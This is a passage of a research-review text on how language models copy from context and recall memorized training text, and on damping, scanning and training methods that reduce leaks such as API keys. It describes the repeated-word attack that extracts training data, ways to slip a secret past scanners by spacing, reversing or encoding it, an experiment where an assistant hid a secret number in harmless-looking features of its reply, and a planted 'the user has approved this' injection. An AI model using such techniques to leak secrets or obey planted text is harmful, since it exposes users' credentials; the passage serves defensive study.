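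The ruling doesn't establish that reproducing memorized code is lawful. This appeal did not decide the complaint's two claims for breach of contract. It is also unclear how the court's reasoning would apply to an assistant that copies a file from its context and leaves out the header, since in that case an existing copy contains a notice.

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich regional court ruled against Suno, whose model generates songs. The court compared memorization to an MP3 file, which stores a song in compressed form, and held that the model itself contains copies. A UK court reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The legal status of text stored in a model's weights may therefore depend on the country.

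### What starts a memorized passage

Lasy and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-Neo-125M that start a memorized passage and those that keep it going. They took passages the model had continued perfectly and shortened the cue until the model wrote something else, which showed roughly where recall began. One shortened cue, for instance, describes Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer. The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who".

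They then searched for *circuits*, small sets of connections between the model's components that account for a particular behaviour. To study how a passage starts, they compared such cues with similar prompts for which the model predicted the right token without having memorized the text. To study how it continues, they added either the next word of the memorized text or the word the model preferred instead. After "is a Pakistani field", the model continues with "hockey", as in the training text, but after "is a Pakistani politician" its output departs from that text.

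A circuit for starting a passage, which used 141 connections (0.43% of the total), also controlled continuation. When Lasy and colleagues replaced the activity on those connections with activity from the other branch, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 13%. The smallest circuit for continuing used 14 connections and had a much weaker effect on whether a passage started. They conclude that circuits for starting a passage can also continue one, but not the reverse. This difference may be one of degree, since their largest circuit for continuing produced 73% of the full effect on the model's choice between the two tokens.

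Stopping recall was easier than causing it. On code from GitHub, replacing activity in the starting circuit cut accuracy on memorized tokens from 78% to 9%. The reverse replacement, which should have restored a memorized passage, raised accuracy only from about 10% to 11%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread across the model.

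The evidence for such a trigger is limited. The experiments used one small model, and the circuits no longer worked as expected when the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages. The test for starting a passage covers only a single token. A circuit that makes the model choose a full stop over "who" might have more to do with ending sentences than with retrieving a passage. Many of the examples are formulaic biographies of athletes, which a model could partly predict from other biographies.

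Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to separate predictable passages from the rest. They collected 64-token passages that were 32-extractable from three Pythia models and trained small image-recognition networks to classify the models' attention patterns. They then compared 54 ways of sorting the passages. The best one had only three categories:

- *Guessed* passages, where the model can work out at least about half of the second part from the first, for example because it repeats or follows a template.
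- *Recalled* passages, which include all other memorized text.
- Passages that the model hasn't memorized.

The networks scored at least 89 out of 100 at distinguishing each of these categories. An earlier scheme, which also separated passages by how often they appeared in the training data, scored only 65 on its hardest category. Repetition in training makes memorization more likely, but Dentan and colleagues found no separate attention pattern for heavily repeated text. They say a software licence that appears 1,000 times looks much like one that appears 50 times.

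The two kinds of memorized text depended on different layers. For guessed passages, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, around layer 6 of the largest model, and often formed diagonal lines from the second part of a passage to the first. For recalled passages, the most informative attention was in the last layers and mostly went to the few tokens before the current one.

The diagonal lines suggest that some text counted as memorized is actually copied from context. If a settings file contains the same block twice, a model that reads the first block can reproduce the second without having seen the file in training. An induction head would produce such a line, but Dentan and colleagues didn't check which heads were responsible. They also didn't remove any attention heads, so the patterns show where the two kinds of passage differ but not what causes the model to write them.

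### Where copying from the context enters

Even true recall depends on the context, which contains the cue. Dentan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that certain words in the cue trigger recall. The model's internal activity at those words carries information about several later tokens, and its general knowledge of language supplies the rest. Attention heads have to move this information from the cue to the place where the model is writing, so the division between copying by attention and recall by MLPs is only approximate.

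Once the model writes recalled text, that text becomes part of its context. Suppose the assistant recalls the licence header for the first new module and then writes nine more modules in the same session. It can copy the header from the first module into the other nine, and an induction head needs no memory of the training data to do this. A researcher could check for this copying by changing a phrase in the first header before the assistant writes the second, then seeing whether the change appears in later headers.

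In a count of memorized text from a long conversation, ten identical headers are not ten independent cases of recall, because the model can copy the later ones from the first. An assistant can also spread a memorized function through a project this way, just as agents spread insecure code, even if it would not have recalled the function a second time.

### When repeating a word leads to other text

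A model can also stop copying from its context and start reproducing text from its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times. After a while it wrote unrelated text instead, some of which came from its training data. Xiong and colleagues report that this attack produced up to 150 times more verbatim training text than ordinary requests.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the breakdown to *attention sinks*. In many models, the first token of a text attracts a large share of attention at later positions, whatever the token is. This seems to help the models write fluently, perhaps because it gives heads somewhere to attend when they have nothing useful to read. Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in two steps:

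1. The first attention layer marks the first token. In Llama-2, heads in this layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.
2. One or two neurons in an early MLP respond to this mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. These values attract attention in later layers.

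A long run of the same word triggers this mechanism by mistake. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if nearly everything it reads is the same token x, then:

output = Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_V W_O) ≈ x W_V W_O

This is what the head would output if x stood alone at the start of a text. Other words at the beginning of the prompt affect the output at first, but their share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. If all positions had equal scores, ten such words would get about 1% of the attention after 1,000 repetitions. Rotary embeddings don't prevent this, because they add nothing to a head's input.

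The model therefore treats the repeated words as if each were the first token. This effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama-2, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. When Yona and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero, the large values mostly disappeared. They also wrote a patch that keeps the neuron at its normal level everywhere after the first token. The patch stopped the breakdown in their examples and changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than two points.

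The explanation doesn't fully account for even the breakdown itself. Repeating some words, such as "dust", doesn't create sinks in Llama-2, but certain pairs of different words do. Several models form sinks in a similar way, but the first layer's method of finding the first token appeared only in Llama-2.

A larger gap is that sinks explain why a model stops repeating a word, but not why it then writes training data. Yona and colleagues say this link remains unclear. In their example, Pythia-12B wrote a short description of 3D printing after 50 repetitions of "as", which they call a rephrasing of a web page in its training data. The two texts share a topic and a few terms, but many other pages explain the same process. Without a reference model, we can't tell whether that page was the source, so the example doesn't settle the question.

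According to Xiong and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues had suggested that the repetition resembles the marker between documents in training. After that marker, the model has to start a new text, and it tends to produce one it has memorized. This fits the finding about sinks, since a model that processes a repeated word like a first token could also process it like the start of a new document. But neither study tested whether the first effect leads to the second.

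### A licence header in both places

Suppose the project now has an open file that starts with a standard open-source licence, and the assistant puts the same licence at the top of its new module. The licence text is in the context and almost certainly in the weights. The output matches both sources, so comparing the text can't show which one the assistant used.

A tester can distinguish text copied from the open file from text reproduced from training by changing the file, as long as the changes are plausible. For example, the tester could replace "without warranty of any kind" with "without guarantee of any kind".

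| Change to the open file | If the assistant copies | If the assistant recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a phrase with equally natural wording | The new phrase appears | The standard phrase appears |
| Keep only the first line of the licence | Only that line appears | The rest may appear too |
| Remove the licence | No licence appears | The standard licence may still appear |
| Replace it with a newly written licence | The new licence appears | The new licence can't appear |

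Only the first change tests the two sources against each other. If the assistant still writes the standard licence after the tester removes it from the file, the weights are enough to produce it, but the assistant may still have copied it from the file when it was there.

The name of a private project's copyright holder probably isn't in the weights, so the assistant must have copied it from the context. It could still have recalled the other nineteen lines of the licence from training. A tester should therefore change one phrase in each sentence of the licence, because the assistant may copy the beginning and then switch to the version it remembers.

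Sometimes the open file and the weights both raise the logit of the same token. Suppose the file adds 3 to the logit of "warranty" and the weights add 4. After the tester replaces "warranty" with "guarantee" in the file, the 3 goes to "guarantee" and the 4 stays with "warranty". If these are the only two candidates, the odds in favour of "warranty" are about 2.7 to 1, since exp(4 − 3) is 2.7. An assistant that always picks the most likely token would still write "warranty", so its output would show no sign of copying, although the file had almost as much influence as the weights.

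If the tester can see the probabilities, they can detect this influence by comparing runs with and without the file. In this example, "guarantee" would have a probability of 27% with the file, far higher than without it. If the tester can see only the output, they can run the assistant repeatedly with random sampling and count how often each phrase appears. "Guarantee" should appear in about a quarter of the runs.

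With access to the weights, a researcher could also remove the induction heads while the licence is in the open file, and compare the result with removing random heads. If the header still appears without the induction heads, the model can produce it without them, and weakening them would not keep it out of the new module. The attention patterns that Dentan and colleagues found might give a further hint. Long diagonal lines back to the open file would suggest copying, while short-range attention in the last layers would suggest recall. They looked only at passages of 64 tokens with no open file, so someone would first have to check that the difference holds in a real project.

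## Reducing copying in a trained model

Engineers can make a trained model copy less without retraining it. They can weaken or remove some of its attention heads, or control which tokens reach the user. Both are forms of *damping*. Most of the evidence comes from research on endless repetition and memorized text, so it applies only indirectly to a leaked API key.

### How copying feeds on its own output

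A model's output becomes part of its context, so the model can copy from itself. Suppose the coding assistant repeats a line while writing a list of test cases. An induction head now has an extra match for that line, and gains another with each further copy. In the earlier example of a head reading 10,000 positions, one match got 23% of the attention and three got 47%. Ten would get 75%. The assistant may keep repeating the line until it reaches its length limit.

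Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured how strong this effect becomes in eleven open models. They put up to 200 copies of a sentence in the context and recorded the probability of each token that would continue the loop. The chance that a loop survives is a product:

P(at least m more copies) = Q_1 · Q_2 · … · Q_m

Here Q_j is the probability that the model completes the j-th further copy without a change. For a typical token, the log-odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, they had reached 6 in one model and 18 in another. If every token in a 20-token sentence had log-odds of 6, the model would complete another copy 95% of the time. At 18, it would leave the loop about once in three million copies.

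A common sampling method can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. In *top-p sampling*, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of, say, 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 90%, no other token remains. With this setting, between 71% and 100% of the passages became locked, depending on the model. Without it, none did, but loops still ran to the length limit almost as often.

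Researchers usually attribute this growing preference to induction heads, though Chen and Wang didn't test that. Other causes probably contribute. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that models fall back on repeating earlier text when they are uncertain how to continue. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on the trained network. Loops are especially common in reasoning models, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), while several models trained to follow instructions looped little.

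### Removing or weakening induction heads

Doan and colleagues tested whether removing induction heads would end such loops. They took 100 texts in which a model had started to repeat itself, and removed heads starting at the point in the text where the repetition began. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top 3% of induction heads, or 31 of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of texts that still looped. Removing larger shares brought the repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced looping somewhat.

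Doan and colleagues take the rebound as a sign that only a small set of heads is responsible, but a badly damaged model may also repeat itself for other reasons. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) found that artificially activating randomly chosen neurons made many normal texts repetitive. Either way, removing more heads doesn't reliably reduce copying.

Weakening the heads seems gentler than removing them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, divided the output of each induction head by a number that grows as the model writes:

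new output = old output / log(t + 2)

Here t is the number of tokens the model has generated. The head has 91% of its normal strength at the first token, 22% at the hundredth and 14% at the thousandth. The researchers report that a model asked to repeat a token 512 times now followed the count accurately, but their table gives a final count of 118.9. The paper was withdrawn on 2 December 2025, which is another reason not to rely on its figures.

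The formula would protect a key poorly in any case, because the strength of the heads depends only on how far the model has got in its reply. If the assistant starts its reply with a 20-token key, the heads fall from 91% to 32% of their normal strength while it writes the key. When it writes a variable name a thousand tokens later, they are at only 14%.

The *repetition neurons* that Hiraoka and Inui found in the MLPs may be a better target for reducing loops. These neurons become more active as a loop continues. Setting them to zero removed the repetition from up to 25% of looping texts, or 35% with the best settings. Doan and colleagues compared such neurons at different depths. Turning off 250 in the middle layers reduced repetition and lowered scores on recognizing patterns from ten examples by at most 7 percentage points, while turning off 250 in the last layers lowered those scores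 by 38 to 68 points.

Neither study tested whether the middle neurons matter for copying a single string, but one result suggests that they might. When Hiraoka and Inui activated repetition neurons partway through a normal text, the model typically finished its sentence and then copied text from before the point of activation. The neurons seem to encourage copying from earlier text in general, so turning them off could also affect useful copying.

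### The cost to learning from examples

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured what models lose along with these heads. They gave two models a few labelled examples and asked for the label of a new one. In one task, strings like XHXH had the label "Foo" and strings without a pattern had the label "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would be right half the time:

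| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 1% at random, in the same layers | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 3% at random, in the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Llama-3-8B therefore lost almost all its ability to do this task. In a separate test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Doing this in 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 58.7% and 61.2%, so the damage comes largely from losing the induction pattern itself.

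The induction heads matched more than identical tokens. In another task, the label depended on whether a pair of words named a fruit and an animal, or a piece of furniture and a profession. The question shared no words with the examples, yet removing 3% of induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%.

Doan and colleagues report that removing three heads causes a drop of about 75 points on such tasks. They probably removed 31 heads to get that drop, because their table shows nearly the same figures for removing 3% of heads.

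Yin and Steinhardt found instead that learning from examples depends mainly on function vector heads, which carry information about the task. To identify these heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, inserted each head's average activity from correct examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Accuracy fell far more when they removed the heads with the largest effect than when they removed induction heads, especially in larger models.

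Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Induction heads do matter more for the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Olsson and colleagues studied. Model size also matters. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples, and the gap widened as models grew, so earlier work on small models could easily have overstated the importance of induction heads.

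These two explanations don't cover Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they also measured accuracy with a few examples, and both of their models were larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt used. An overlap between induction heads and function vector heads explains some of the difference. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both scores, but a typical induction head scores higher as a function vector head than about nine in ten other heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, removing induction heads did little harm only if they spared the top function vector heads. When they didn't spare them, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads.

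Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests, the correct answer didn't appear in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens could not supply it. Crosbie and Shutova's model had to answer "Foo" or "Bar", and both words were in the examples. On this reading, the studies are compatible, and a model needs function vector heads to work out what the task is and induction heads when the answer has to come from the context.

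An engineer might therefore remove induction heads, spare the function vector heads, and keep much of the model's ability to learn a task from examples. But the coding assistant would still have trouble copying variable names. Bajaj and colleagues found that Llama could hardly copy a list of 14 letters with 50 induction heads removed.

How much performance a model loses when its copying is reduced may also depend on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rely more on induction heads if they are deepened during training by duplicating layers, or if they run the same layers several times. In one model deepened this way, the twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in its original four layers.

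### Pruning heads to reduce memorized text

Removing heads can also reduce recall from weights. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL and cut the number of memorized passages the model reproduced by 91.5%. Its predictions on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved slightly.

They didn't choose the heads for their role in copying or memorization. They gave every head a switch and trained only the switches, on part of WikiText, to minimize:

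max(0, loss with some heads off − original loss) + 0.0001 · Σ_h s_h

Here s_h is a number between 0 and 1 for head h, and the head is on if s_h exceeds 0.5. The first term penalizes worse predictions, and the second penalizes each head that stays on. Training therefore tends to switch off heads that aren't needed to predict Wikipedia text.

The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorized and counted how often it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They measured general performance by *perplexity*, which falls as predictions improve:

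| Model | Heads kept | Passages reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, intact | 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2-XL, chosen heads removed | 471 | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL, random heads removed | 471 | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B, intact | 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B, chosen heads removed | 650 | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random heads removed | 650 | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Removing random heads reduced memorized text even more in GPT-2-XL, but it left the model with a perplexity of 147, at which it can hardly write anything useful. The choice of heads therefore affects how well the model can still predict text.

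Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the experiment with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. This time the switches removed 558 heads from GPT-2-XL. The number of passages fell to 1,133, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 61.3% to 61.5%. Random removal cut accuracy to 20.1%. (The counts of memorized passages after random removal are identical in the two experiments, although the number of removed heads differs, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

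It is less clear why pruning harms the model more on memorized text than on ordinary text. In the intact GPT-2-XL, heads put over 95% of their attention on a single position 1.8 times as often on memorized passages as on others, and pruning reduced this ratio to 1.3. The average gap between the two highest logits fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorized text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that these changes occur together, so what causes what remains unknown.

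The 91.5% reduction is also less complete than it sounds. If a model has a 93% chance of getting each of the 32 tokens right, given that all the earlier ones were right, it reproduces about 8.5% of passages exactly. The pruned model may therefore still reproduce a long stretch of many passages before it makes a mistake. The researchers also counted only passages that the intact model had reproduced, so the count could only fall and would exclude any passage that the pruned model newly reproduced.

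Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each pruned model's usefulness only on the benchmark they had used to choose which heads to remove. The WikiText score may have improved partly because the switches adapted the model to Wikipedia. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, and neither it nor the Pythia models were trained to follow instructions. The researchers tested neither code nor copying from context, and they don't report how many of the removed heads were induction heads. A pruned coding assistant might recite fewer licence headers but still copy the API key perfectly, or it might no longer be able to copy a function name.

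### Blocking repeated text as the model writes

Programs that run a model can reduce copying without changing its attention heads, by adjusting the logits just before they pick a token. The strictest method is *n-gram blocking*, which forbids any token that would complete a run of n tokens already in the context. With n set to 4, the model can copy at most three consecutive tokens from the context.

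In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested blocking on Llama-3-70B. It lowered the model's score by almost one point on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, and by more than ten percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Weidmann and colleagues favour a softer penalty, which they call DRY. If the last n tokens match an earlier run, DRY lowers the logit of the token that followed that run:

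penalty = 0.8 · 1.75^(n − 2), for n of 2 or more

By default, a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so that DRY doesn't damage formatting. An API key in quotation marks therefore starts a new match. With the usual settings, the penalty is 0.8 at the third token of the key, 7.5 at the seventh and 23 at the ninth. An assistant that always picks the most likely token, and prefers each correct token by odds of 1,000 to 1, would copy the first six tokens and get the seventh wrong.

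This would keep a thief from getting the correct key, but it would also corrupt any string that a user wanted back. Chen and Wang report that when users asked for word-for-word repetition, DRY lowered the share of completed requests from over 90% to about 10%. On a stricter set of copying tasks, DRY reduced one model's successes from 126 to 29 out of 160 attempts, and another's from 120 to 17.

Weidmann and colleagues describe the effect on exact copying more favourably. They measured how often the model's next token continued a repeat of earlier text, and counted a lower rate as an improvement even when the task was to copy a text exactly. A correct copy consists almost entirely of such tokens, so a lower rate on that task suggests worse copying.

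The two studies also report different effects on mathematics. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on Llama-3-70B, while Chen and Wang found a loss of 2.5 to 14.2 points on smaller models, which they attribute to calculations reusing expressions. Model size may explain the difference, since a larger model may score the right token far enough above the others that it still ranks first after a moderate penalty.

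An older method penalizes every token that has already appeared, whether or not it continues a match. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty broke code generation in one model. In 22 of 30 attempts to write a Rust program, the output ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. A milder penalty did not affect the code.

Chen and Wang's alternative counts how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. The penalty starts at two earlier occurrences and triples with each further one. In 1,800 attempts at structured text such as tables and lists, DRY left 150 loops that ran to the length limit, while the alternative left one. Accuracy in mathematics returned to normal, and the models succeeded in 76 and 62 of the 160 copying attempts.

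The method is more selective because software can distinguish a loop from an ordinary copy by counting earlier occurrences of the text. This doesn't work for a leak, because a key has appeared only once before the model first copies it, and the count-based penalty would let that copy through.

### Comparing the output with a list

A *secret scanner* checks text for credentials before it leaves the system. Some scanners look for patterns typical of credentials, such as the fixed prefix that a service puts on its keys or a long string that looks random. Others compare the text with a list of protected values, which a company can build automatically if it already stores its keys in one place.

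A list identifies which strings are secret, which is information that an attention head lacks. A scanner can therefore use the list to block the API key without affecting variable names or file paths. The same method works for other text that someone can specify in advance, such as a hidden prompt or a function under a restrictive licence.

The scanner has to act before the assistant sends the text. If the assistant sends its reply one token at a time, most of a key may already have been sent by the time the scanner finds a complete match. The software can prevent this by always holding back the most recent text, up to the length of the longest protected string.

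Near-copies are harder to stop. A model can put spaces between the characters of a key, write it backwards or encode it in another alphabet. A scanner can undo simple changes before it compares the strings, but it can't anticipate every encoding. In the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, an assistant expressed each digit of a secret number through a harmless-looking feature of its reply. Some companies store only fingerprints of their secrets, computed so that nobody can work back to the originals. This protects the stored secrets, but a fingerprint usually changes completely when one character of the secret changes, so it can only detect exact matches.

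For longer texts, a scanner may look for shared runs of tokens. If it blocks any run of eight tokens from a protected function, a 50-token copy with every eighth token changed would pass, although 44 of its tokens match the original. Translations and paraphrases would also pass, including the kind that models wrote after losing their token induction heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite a 2023 paper in which Ippolito and colleagues argue that blocking exact copies of memorized text "gives a false sense of privacy".

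### A key and a commit hash

Suppose the coding assistant's context contains both the API key and a *commit hash*, a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that identifies one saved version of the project. The user asks for a release note that names the version that fixed a bug. The assistant should copy the hash exactly and leave out the key.

Both are random-looking strings that appear once in the context, so an induction head can copy either. Nobody seems to have tested such a pair, but the mechanisms and the experiments above suggest these results:

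| Control | API key | Commit hash |
|---|---|---|
| Removing enough token induction heads | Probably contains errors | Probably contains errors |
| n-gram blocking or DRY | Breaks off partway | Breaks off partway |
| Scanner for typical forms | Usually blocked | Sometimes blocked by mistake |
| Scanner with a list of secrets | Exact copy blocked | Copied normally |

General damping may hurt the user more than the thief. Suppose it lowers the chance of an exact copy to 12% for both the user's hash and the key the thief wants. On average, the user gets a wrong hash in about seven out of eight release notes, and may not notice. If attempts are independent, a thief who can ask 20 times and try each result has a better than 90% chance of getting the key.

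A selective control needs information about which string is secret. The software around the model often has this information, because it loaded the settings file and can mark the values in it. The mark has to stay with the string when a tool prints it or the assistant copies it into another file.

The scanner also has to check where the output is going, because the same key belongs in a command that logs in to the payment service but not in a public release note. If it blocked every copy of a listed secret, it would stop the assistant from doing legitimate work.

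Finally, the control must check who authorized the copy. Permission has to come from a source that a web page can't imitate, such as a button in the program. A request in the context isn't enough, because an attacker can plant the sentence "the user has approved this" in a web page.

If the software has all this information, it can hide the key from the model. It replaces the key with a name such as `PAYMENT_KEY` before the model reads the file, and inserts the real value only when an approved command runs. The assistant can then copy the name as accurately as it copies the commit hash. This works only for secrets the software recognizes, and it prevents the assistant from helping with problems in the key itself, such as a missing character.

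## Training models to copy less, or to copy through a separate part

Developers who train a model, unlike people who use a finished one, can make copying less useful during training or build in a separate part for copying that software can monitor. Researchers have tried both, though neither project was meant to protect secrets. Others have changed training to reduce what a model recalls from its weights, which is largely a separate problem.

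### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Linguists call a word that occurs only once in a text a *hapax legomenon*. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, named their training method HAPAX after it. Ordinary training scores a model's prediction of every token. HAPAX skips a token if it completes a pair of neighbouring tokens that has already occurred in the context:

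skip x_j if (x_j−1, x_j) = (x_i−1, x_i) for some earlier position i

loss = average of −log p(x_t) over the tokens that HAPAX doesn't skip

In the line "the cat sat and the cat ran and the cat sat", with one token per word, HAPAX skips the second "cat" because "the cat" has occurred before. It counts "ran" and the second "and" because "cat ran" and "ran and" are new. It skips the last three words because "and the", "the cat" and "cat sat" are repeats. If a training file contains the same `api_key =` line twice, HAPAX skips the whole second copy of the key, so training doesn't reward the model for reproducing it.

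The rule also penalizes copying. HAPAX skips any token that has already followed the current token in that context, so a simple induction head is wrong at every token that counts toward the loss. At the second "cat", it would predict "sat", and the loss penalizes this because the next word is "ran". A model trained this way should learn to avoid repeating itself, and some of its heads might come to work like copy suppression heads.

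### How much copying HAPAX removed

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX skipped 31.7%. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also treats similar tokens (such as "National" with and without a space before it) as repeats, skipped 52.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 89%.

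To test whether the HAPAX model copied badly just because it learned from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that skipped equally many tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, this model copied the random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. So the HAPAX model copied badly because of which tokens it skipped, not how many.

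The HAPAX model scored 13.3% at step 5,000 but seems to have regained some copying ability after that. If the ordinary model still scored about 94% at the end of training, a 66% reduction would put the HAPAX model at about 32%.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one head in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the right token when the model needed to copy it, compared with two of the ordinary model's top ten. We would expect this from a loss that penalizes simple induction.

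Some matching probably survives because models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and put it into a model with random weights. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so some heads apparently tend to match repeated text before any training.

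Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly, but failed. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from the neighbouring position and kept copying. When they reset the weights of every head whose induction score exceeded 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way of copying as long as it improves their predictions.

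### What the HAPAX model could still learn from examples

Şahin and colleagues gave both models five examples of a task and asked for the answer to a new case. In *extractive* tasks the answer is in the question, and in *abstractive* tasks the model has to supply it. Both models' accuracy on some of them appears here:

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
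| Copy a person's name out of a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Say whether a review is positive or negative | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| The same, with the right label missing from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

The HAPAX model did worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks where the models differed significantly. It did better on 13 of 22 abstractive tasks. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28.

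The last two rows of the table explain much of that change. The ordinary model gets many reviews right by copying a label from the examples, and fails almost completely when the right label isn't there to copy. But without the right label, any model that copies one will answer wrongly, so the 26 wins partly reflect how badly copying misleads the ordinary model and don't necessarily mean that the HAPAX model learned the tasks better. The HAPAX model's accuracy was also low on many of them. For instance, it translated 2.3% of Japanese words correctly, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary model.

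Even so, these results are strong evidence against the idea that all in-context learning depends on induction heads. The HAPAX model began to learn abstractive tasks from examples at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, without the sudden appearance of induction heads. This agrees with the ablation evidence that a model needs induction heads mainly when the answer has to come from the context. Function vector heads and concept heads still formed under HAPAX.

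Olsson and colleagues saw a sudden jump in how much a model's predictions benefit from earlier text. The HAPAX results show that this jump mostly reflected the model starting to copy. The HAPAX model never had the jump. When Şahin and colleagues measured the benefit only at tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying a repeated pair, the ordinary model had no sudden jump either, and the two models did about equally well.

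When asked to repeat the first of five words, the HAPAX model did no better than picking one of them at random, which would be right 20% of the time. That makes it too unreliable for tasks that need exact text, such as reproducing a quotation, a function name or a commit hash. It also predicts ordinary text much worse. At step 5,000 its loss was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the ordinary model, so on average it gave the right token only about a third as much probability.

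As a welcome side effect, the HAPAX model's continuations were rated more fluent than the ordinary model's by another language model, which rated 84% of the ordinary model's as not fluent. For example, when both models continued a sentence about a woman who had died, the ordinary model repeated "St. Louis" over and over, while the HAPAX model wrote a readable but implausible biography in which she had belonged to the Patriots, the Red Sox and the Celtics.

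HAPAX would probably also protect against some threats more than others. A model trained this way should make mistakes when copying a random API key. But its concept heads scored about as high as the ordinary model's, so it might still pass on the meaning of a planted instruction using different words. Nobody has tested either of these predictions.

### A separate pointer for copying

Godey and Artzi took the opposite approach and made copying easier. Their copy-paste models have the usual output layer, which can choose any token in the vocabulary, and a *pointer*, which can choose only tokens in the context. The pointer works like a single attention head, with a query q_t at the current position and a key k_τ at each position τ in the context:

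α_t(τ) = softmax over τ of (k_τ · q_t / √D)

p_copy(v) = Σ α_t(τ), over all positions τ that hold token v

D is the length of the vectors. If the API key appears three times in the context, the weights on all three copies add up.

A *gate* decides how much the pointer contributes. Godey and Artzi added a special "copy" token to the vocabulary. The model never writes this token, but the probability that the output layer gives it, c_t, sets the gate. The pointer can also decline to copy by attending to a *sink*, an extra slot that holds no text (not to be confused with the attention sinks that form on the first token of a prompt). If s_t is the share of the pointer's attention on this slot, the full prediction is:

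λ_t = c_t · (1 − s_t)

p(v) = (1 − λ_t) · p_vocab(v) + λ_t · p_copy(v)

Suppose the assistant has just written `T9`, the first token of the key. The gate is 0.9 and the sink gets 0.1 of the attention, so λ_t is 0.81. If the pointer gives `xK` a probability of 0.95 and the output layer gives it 0.01, the combined probability is 0.77, nearly all of it from the pointer. The model learns to use the pointer and the gate from the ordinary next-token loss, with no separate training signal for when to copy.

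### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Most copy-paste models predicted the second half of a repeated random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. An ordinary model did worse than uniform guessing when 1,024 tokens came before the repeat. Copy-paste models have only 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15, so the pointer seems to do much of the copying that these heads normally do.

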